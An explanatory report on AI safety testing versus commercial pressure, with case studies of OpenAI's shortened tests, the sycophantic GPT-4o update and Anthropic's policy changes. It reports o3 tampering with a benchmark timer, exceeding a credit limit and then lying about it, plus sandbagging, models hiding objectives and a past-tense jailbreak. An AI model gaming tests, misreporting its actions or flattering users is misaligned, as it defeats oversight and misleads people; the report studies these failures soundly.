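# Safety testing of current AI models and the pressure to keep developing: how companies and governments strike the balance

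## What safety testing involves and what waiting costs

Safety testing examines what harm an AI model could do and whether its safeguards work. It matters most for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the most part, the company that builds a model decides how long to test it and what results are good enough for release. Governments have begun to claim a role in these decisions, some through laws and some through agreements with the companies.

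Testing takes time, and a company earns nothing from a finished model until the model is released. But too little testing can expose millions of users to a serious flaw. How long a company should delay release depends on how good the tests are and on who bears the consequences when something goes wrong.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from that data. In post-training, developers use worked examples and rewards for good answers to shape the model for use. They then build it into a product by adding features such as a chat window, web access and filters. ChatGPT, for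 example, is a system built around the model GPT-5. In the last two stages, developers deploy the product, then monitor and update it.

Developers test models at several of these points. During post-training, they alternate between adjusting the model and testing it. Most of the public argument is about pre-deployment evaluation, in which a company tests a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before deploying it. Companies publish the results in a document called a system card. Many also have a safety framework, a published policy that ties test results to protections. Under a typical clause, the company adds tighter security and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated such a framework, and several developers switched on the stronger protections because their tests could not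 rule out the danger.

AI companies can deploy a model externally, to customers or the public, or internally, for their own work. If internal deployment comes first, a test just before public release happens after the model has already worked on the company's own software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic told investors there that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It warned that misbehaviour in that work could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of later models.

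Outsiders see little of how AI companies use their models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a public product goes wrong, people notice and the company often fixes it, but internal use produces no such signal. It contrasts this with drug companies, which must send detailed trial protocols to the American regulator before and during testing. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), researchers know far less about how AI companies decide on internal use than about their public releases, and some suspect that formal procedures for it are largely absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose what an internal model can do, what they use it for, which protections apply and who is in charge of it. According to *Internal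 Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still unclear whether European law covers internal deployment at all.

External deployment also varies in how open it is. In a staged release, a company first gives the model to a small group of trusted users, then widens access as evidence comes in. The company can keep the model on its own servers, where it can still restrict or withdraw it, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the model, even if it turns out to have problems that the tests missed.

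### What the tests can show

Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, measure what a model could do on its own or in the hands of someone who wanted to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A success like this is solid evidence that a model has the capability, but a failure is harder to interpret because the testers may have prompted the model badly. In experiments, models have also sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging. Some dangers can't be fully tested because that would mean doing part of the work of developing a weapon.

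Behaviour tests, or alignment tests, examine how a model tends to act, including whether it deceives, exceeds its instructions or tells people what they want to hear. In one experiment, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the others on standard benchmarks. Ability tests can therefore miss faults in behaviour. Behaviour tests are reliable only if the model acts the same way in real use, and models now more often distinguish a test from a real task. Nolan reported that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company said its ability to measure alignment "may decline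 as a result".

Safeguards limit what a model will do or who may use it. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and controlling access. Developers test safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or automated systems play the attacker. Researchers found, for example, that putting a harmful request into the past tense was sometimes enough to get past a model's refusal training. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but finding none is much weaker evidence of safety, because results vary with who is on the red team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model has. Attacks have been succeeding less often, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the success rate as relatively high. Developers combine several safeguards in the hope that one will stop what another misses.

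Post-deployment monitoring means watching a model in use for harm, misuse or unexpected behaviour, with the option to restrict or withdraw it. It can catch problems that laboratory tests miss. In one medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. But by the time monitoring detects a fault, patients have already been exposed to it. Monitoring also requires the developer to see how the model is being used, which rules it out for most uses of downloaded models.

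Researchers call the difference between a model's test results and its real-world performance the evaluation gap. The value of adding a week of testing to a schedule therefore depends on how well the tests predict that performance.

### Where the pressure comes from

Anthropic's finances are unusually visible because of its share offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, gave the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. That was 45% more than three months earlier, but Mowshowitz considered it disappointing, partly because the company's models had competed poorly with its rivals' for a time. He put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or some twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company has to keep growing fast to pay for that. By the same account, however, it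 had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow in the first half of the year, so it could have survived a month's delay to one model, though the delay would have been expensive.

The share offering gave Anthropic new shareholders with an interest in growth. *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Deccan Chronicle, called it the biggest of all time. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The company's legal form gives it some room to put other goals ahead of shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a public benefit corporation must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI. The board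 decides how much profit the company should give up for a longer test. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business.

Commercial pressure affects safeguards as well as release dates. In September 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interruptions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fewer interruptions may mean that the filters have become more accurate or that they let more through, and customers have no easy way of knowing which.

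Rivalry between companies adds to the pressure to keep developing, because a developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. The stakes are higher if companies expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors, because a company could then use a small lead to build a larger one. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. He also concluded that Anthropic would adopt pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast capabilities improve, only if the rest of the industry did the same.

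Governments face a similar problem, because a country that slows its developers for safety may fall behind one that does not. In American debates, that rival is China. Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, reported that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft called for such measures in September 2026, critics answered that regulation could stifle innovation, and that competition with China was among the concerns.

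Users also lose out when a release is delayed. Some studies found that software developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20 to 30% faster, and people hope for much larger gains in medicine and science. If a company holds a model for a month, most of its benefits still arrive a month later, but people it would have helped during that month go without. This is the most respectable argument for speed, and it applies whatever the company's motives are.

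### Two disputes that people often confuse

People disagree about how long to hold back a finished model for testing. They also disagree about whether testers should look mainly for harms that already occur, such as bad medical advice and fake intimate images, or for harms that more capable models might cause, such as engineered pathogens or AI systems that escape human control. People who agree on one of these questions may disagree on the other.

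Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, calls for tests, limits on autonomous action and reports of failures now, but opposes restricting what AI is able to do. He bases his case on present evidence. Stanford University counted 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though some of that rise could come from wider use and better reporting. Anthropic, by contrast, warns in its prospectus of future "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and in the same document sets out plans for very rapid development.

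Confusing the two disputes leads to bad remedies. Most company safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on advanced autonomy, and give less attention to surveillance or fake intimate images. Doubling the test period under such a framework would do little for the victim of a fake image. Evidence is also harder to get for future dangers. Governments that act early may impose ineffective or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may wait too long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

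### A simple model of the trade-off

A little arithmetic makes the first dispute clearer. What follows is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a company tests a finished model for T days before release. Each day of delay costs c. The model has a serious flaw with probability q, and the flaw would do harm H if it reached the public. Testing finds the flaw at a daily rate λ (lambda), so the chance that it stays hidden after T days, if it exists, is exp(−λT). The expected total cost is then

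C(T) = cT + qH·exp(−λT).

The delay term rises steadily with T, while the harm term falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Testing should stop on the day when one more day costs as much as the harm it can be expected to prevent, that is, when c = λqH·exp(−λT). Solving for T gives

T = (1/λ)·ln(λqH/c),

or zero if that number is negative.

In this example, c = $5 million, q = 5%, H = $10 billion and λ = 0.05, a rate at which testers would find half of all such flaws in about two weeks. The expected harm with no testing is $500 million. The first day of testing costs $5 million and removes about $25 million of that harm. Each further day removes less, but still more than it costs until about day 32. The US government's voluntary review allows 30 days, but the similarity is a coincidence. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes. Its last column counts all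 of the harm, whoever suffers it.

| Assumption | Best T for the decision-maker | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 32 days | $261 million |
| Developer bears only a fifth of the harm | 0 days | $500 million |
| Weak tests, λ = 0.01 | 0 days | $500 million |
| Strong tests, λ = 0.10 | 23 days | $165 million |

In the second row, the developer counts only $2 billion of the $10 billion. The first day of testing then saves it $5 million and costs it $5 million, so it releases at once, and other people bear most of the risk. Something like this could plausibly happen in practice, because many harms from AI fall on third parties and the law on who must pay for them is unsettled. Insurance may not cover these harms either. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

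With weak tests the best T is again zero, but for a different reason. The decision-maker counts every dollar of harm, but the tests find too little to justify waiting. A legal minimum of 32 days would help when the developer ignores harm to others, cutting the total cost from $500 million to $261 million. With weak tests, the same rule would raise the total to about $523 million. The remedy there is better tests, which can shorten the wait as well as reduce the harm, as the last row of the table shows. A best T of zero still leaves $500 million of expected harm, and a company might do better to restrict access or keep the model off the market, options that the formula does not include.

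The model also assumes that all learning stops at release, whereas real companies learn from use, and a staged release lets them do so while few people are exposed. That argues for a shorter wait before the first small step and a longer one before the last. The model treats the daily cost c as fixed, but the real cost depends on what rivals do. It rises sharply if a competitor is about to launch and shrinks if everyone agrees to wait. The model also measures harm in money, so a 5% chance of losing $10 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $500 million. Few people would accept that if the harm were irreversible, as in a pandemic.

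H is also unknown. With the other numbers kept as in the starting case, the formula gives no testing if H is $1 billion and 78 days if H is $100 billion. Two careful people using the same formula and test results could disagree by eleven weeks about how long to test, only because they imagine different accidents.

### How rivalry lowers precaution

Theorists have studied the effect of rivals more directly than the other omissions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at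 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Reducing safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s times e to the team. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the reduction only adds risk. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. Halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

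Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities, a result the paper describes as surprising. When every team can see every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, divided by enmity, so a close race is dangerous. Companies that publish scores on the same benchmarks come closest to this case. In the example with two teams and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

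More competitors mean more danger, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, adding teams can reduce the danger. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the formula gives a 4.7% chance of disaster with two teams and 4.0% with five.

The model assumes a single race with one prize, but AI companies have so far released one system after another, and the lead has changed hands. A company that loses a month can win it back, which should weaken the effect. The percentages therefore mean little outside the model. The direction of the effect is more believable, and it matches the companies' own explanations of why they will not slow down alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams or the number of separate teams,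 by building trust, merging projects or agreeing on limits that each team would abandon if left to itself.

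## OpenAI in April 2025: shorter tests and a withdrawn update

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers got to check new models for dangers from months to days. Over the next three weeks the company revised its safety framework, released a frontier model called o3, and shipped a ChatGPT update that it had to withdraw. OpenAI published two accounts of the failed update, which show in unusual detail how a company decides that a model is ready.

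### Days instead of months

The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and Windows Central noted that they did not find dangerous capabilities until two months in. A one-week test would miss such capabilities unless testers have become much faster since then.

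The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI defended its shorter tests by pointing to automation, and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves a lot of time when a test consists of questions with checkable answers, because a computer can put thousands of them to a model overnight.

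It saves less on the work that worried the newspaper's sources. To estimate how much help a determined attacker could get from a model in making a biological weapon, testers may fine-tune it, which means training a copy further on specialised data. That takes custom datasets and outside experts. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on its o3-mini model gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

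A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that the company continues to train after testing, instead of the final model. OpenAI maintained that the two were nearly identical. Both could be right, because a little more training rarely changes a model's knowledge of viruses but can change its behavior, as OpenAI found out two weeks later.

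The sources were anonymous, and six months is a long testing period to use as a baseline. In the eleven months before the report, OpenAI had published safety findings on six systems, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Testing each for six months, one after another, would have taken three years. Releasing models this often made some shortening inevitable, and OpenAI could reuse many of its tests. But neither fact explains why it would skip the slow tests on its most capable models.

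### The revised framework and its clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's counterpart to Anthropic's safety framework, also makes the case for automated tests. Under its second version, published on 15 April, every model it covers goes through automated tests before deployment. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders then reviews the results and can accept them or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Because the slower tests are optional, a model can be released to the public on automated results alone.

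The framework tracks three capability areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability makes an existing route to such harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability opens a new route, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

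The most disputed passage concerns rivals. Another company might develop or release a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only on these conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
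- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards at a level more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim.

The argument for the clause is about marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds when similar models already exist. If anyone can get weapons advice from an unprotected model, strict filters on ChatGPT will stop few attackers but will still hinder biologists with honest questions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

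Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and consulted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The main worry is a race to the bottom, which OpenAI mentions in the framework. A promise to stay more protective than a careless rival is weak, because the rival may have almost no safeguards. If several companies adopted the same clause, the safeguards of the least careful developer in the industry would become the minimum for all of them. The requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully rise is much stronger. But OpenAI would judge this itself, probably just after a competitor's launch, and the framework does not define "meaningfully".

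Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI can do this without announcing a change in its requirements.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires and which it only allows or encourages. They concluded that it guarantees no practice that would reduce risk. This finding is about the framework's wording, and a company may do more than its policy requires. But a policy matters most when the company would rather not follow it, and outsiders can then hold the company only to what the policy says.

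The new version also dropped persuasion from the list of tracked risks. According to Fortune, this made tests for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary rather than mandatory. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and was better handled through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

### METR's fifteen days with o3

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April, one day after publishing the new framework. They were the first models it launched under that framework. OpenAI reported in the system card that its Safety Advisory Group had found that neither model had High capability in any tracked area.

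METR, a research non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, had tested the models before release. It worked with earlier checkpoints over 15 days, according to the summary OpenAI included in the card. OpenAI also shared some of its own test results with METR and helped interpret them.

In fifteen days of testing, METR estimated that o3 could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks lasting about an hour and a half, which was longer than it had expected from the trend in earlier models. It also detected o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1% of all attempts. One task was to make a computation on a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time.

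Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found something similar. It gave o3 a budget of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and, when an administrator asked about it, falsely reported that it had stayed within the original budget.

METR did not think its results pointed to a significant risk of catastrophe from o3, but it could not rule out that the model had hidden some of its abilities. It saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but sandbagging would not necessarily show up there, and detecting it reliably would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. According to OpenAI's summary, outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a fully trained model, and stronger assurances might require tests during development. A third week on the same terms would have given METR more of o3's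 attempts to study, but no more access to the reasoning behind them.

Some coverage treated METR's access as further evidence of shrinking test periods. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, includes a clarification that METR did not mean to suggest it had less time to test o3 than o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

### The update to GPT-4o

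Eight days after releasing o3, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, an older model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a far more detailed account, including a warning from OpenAI's own testers, which the first explanation had left out.

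The problem arose in post-training, when OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs signal probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

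An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 4 points above a flattering one, while signals based on approval score the flattering answer 5 points higher. If one change gives the approval signals 30% of the total weight, the candid answer still scores higher overall, by 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 1.3 points. If a second change raises their share to 50%, the flattering answer scores half a point higher and training starts to push the model towards flattery, which neither change would have caused alone.

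OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and invented facts, but had used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work had not become part of the release process.

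A small number of users also tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares how two groups react to different versions. These users seemed to like it.

Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the model to get a sense of how it behaves, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". The only warning came from these checks, in which some staff said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

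OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes it as endorsing harmful ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It had been slow to notice how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

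OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also changed its release rules. Behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is staff impressions and the user trial looks good. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It planned an earlier trial phase with volunteers for some releases, and said it would announce small updates and list their known limitations. None of these changes set a minimum test period.

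### More time or a different test

OpenAI does not mention a shortage of time in its accounts of the update. Running the same tests for longer would probably not have stopped it. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and they did. That was the wrong measurement, and another month of testing would only have made it more precise. A stricter reading of the Preparedness Framework would not have helped either, because the framework covers incremental updates only when they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

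A suitable test could have been quick. In one simple design, testers ask a model the same question twice, with the user leaning towards the right answer the first time and a wrong one the second, and count how often the model changes its answer to agree. A computer could run thousands of these pairs in a day. This supports OpenAI's claim that automation can make up for shorter testing periods, provided that testers choose the right tests to automate.

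Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe checks. The company already had a reason to hold the update back, but its rules gave that reason too little weight. A longer schedule might have helped a little, because a team about to launch is more likely to ignore a vague worry than a team with a week to investigate it.

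Longer testing would have helped most with effects that build up slowly. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Praise that is pleasant on the first day may irritate users after a month or make a lonely user dependent, and only a month-long trial can detect either effect.

A slower rollout would also have limited the damage. The update took about a day to reach everyone, and OpenAI took about two more to see the problem. If OpenAI had paused at 1% of weekly users, the flattering model would have reached some 5 million people instead of as many as 500 million. Such a pause has little downside. But OpenAI would have had to read the small group's complaints as well as its approval scores, because the earlier trial had already produced good scores.

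The complaints in the Financial Times are about a different kind of test. Skilled people need weeks to fine-tune a model to look for dangerous biological skills, and GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to discover. A schedule of days leaves too little time for tests like these. The failure of the GPT-4o update is poor evidence that OpenAI was moving too fast on weapons risks. Its quick recovery is no evidence that its pace was safe, because a company can withdraw a flattering chatbot in a day but can't take back instructions for a pathogen.

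### Test periods and outside access in late 2026

The stakes have risen a great deal since April 2025, when o3 did not reach High in any category. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its current flagship, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's system card lists it as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical capability, and High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

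Outside testers still get weeks with a model before its launch. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, gives the clearest dates in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, 18 days after first access. OpenAI launched the model four days later. SecureBio's 18 days are close to the 15 METR had with o3, though the two groups tested for different things.

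The test was short, but SecureBio's access was better suited to the job, and it found a real weakness early enough for OpenAI to fix it before launch. SecureBio received several versions of the model, including one without any biological safeguards, so it could measure what the model was able to do separately from what it would agree to do. It also tested the model's own refusals with the external filters turned off. In one of these tests, SecureBio asked the model to help get a dangerous DNA order past commercial suppliers' checks. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every time under these conditions, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered only if someone had bypassed the filters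 or had permission to work without them.

OpenAI has also expanded its tests of behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) includes alignment evaluations by Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, as well as mental health tests in which simulated users pressure the model. These conversations resemble the failure of April 2025 much more closely than a fixed list of questions does. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on internal deployment and deception.

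OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, appeared on the day SecureBio began work on GPT-6.2. That made three system cards in eleven weeks. At that pace, even an 18-day test takes up most of the time between releases.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law and uses it alongside the Preparedness Framework. It lists harmful manipulation among the serious risks, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and believes that monitoring after deployment may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring caught the sycophantic update within days, but OpenAI had already released it to all its users.

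### A lawsuit over a user's death

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at age 16. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety tests in 2024 to release it before a rival's model. Windows Central cited an earlier report in which a source said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether GPT-4o was safe to release.

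Adam Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update came out, so the update played no part in his death. But the complaint describes a similar fault, a chatbot that went along with a user when it should not have. Families who bring such a case have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the harm, which is harder than showing it gave bad answers. If courts hold OpenAI liable, longer or better tests will make more financial sense.

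OpenAI denied causing the death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

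## Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It limited access to about fifty organisations because it thought the model was too good at breaking into computer systems for a general release. Six weeks before this unusually cautious decision, the company had dropped a promise to pause its work whenever its safeguards were not ready.

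### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a version of its safety framework, set required safeguards for each dangerous capability. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These included filters that withstand persistent misuse and security strong enough to keep criminals from stealing the model's weights. If Anthropic could not provide such protections even in a temporary form, it would withdraw the model. It would also "pause training" of any equally capable model until the security was ready, though weak filters alone would not trigger a pause.

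A footnote contained an exception similar to OpenAI's clause on rivals. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

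| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in building a highly capable model | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All rivals with such models can show strong safeguards | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
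| A rival presses ahead with weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its tests could not support the old rules. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. The company added that the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and that no developer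 could meet the highest security requirements alone.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They expected a real pause to alarm the public and politicians far more than a report admitting that risk is high. They also worried that other companies would now weaken their own frameworks, many of which were modelled on Anthropic's. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could be very expensive.

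Others were more critical. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the revision as part of a trend of AI companies weakening their commitments as the profit incentive grows. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated it as a matter of trust. He pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. The objection about trust is hard to answer. The exception in the footnote was public, but according to Williams and Freund, many people had understood the pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

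To make up for the change, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Anthropic writes these reports itself, and version 3.0 requires outside review only under narrow conditions. Anthropic has since amended the policy several times. In April it clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's mission, the power to request outside reviews. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

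### What the tests of Mythos found

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking. It listed cyberattacks as a capability for further study, and Anthropic said it would consider releasing models with advanced hacking skills in phases. Version 3.0 left cyberattacks out altogether. Williams and Freund guessed that the company no longer thought cyberattacks likely to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because of the risk of cyberattacks.

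An attacker must find a software flaw and then build an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. Mythos Preview was good at both. It scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities, according to Paath's *Claude Mythos Preview & Project Glasswing*, which cites Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, so Mythos Preview failed about half as often. Anthropic also reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

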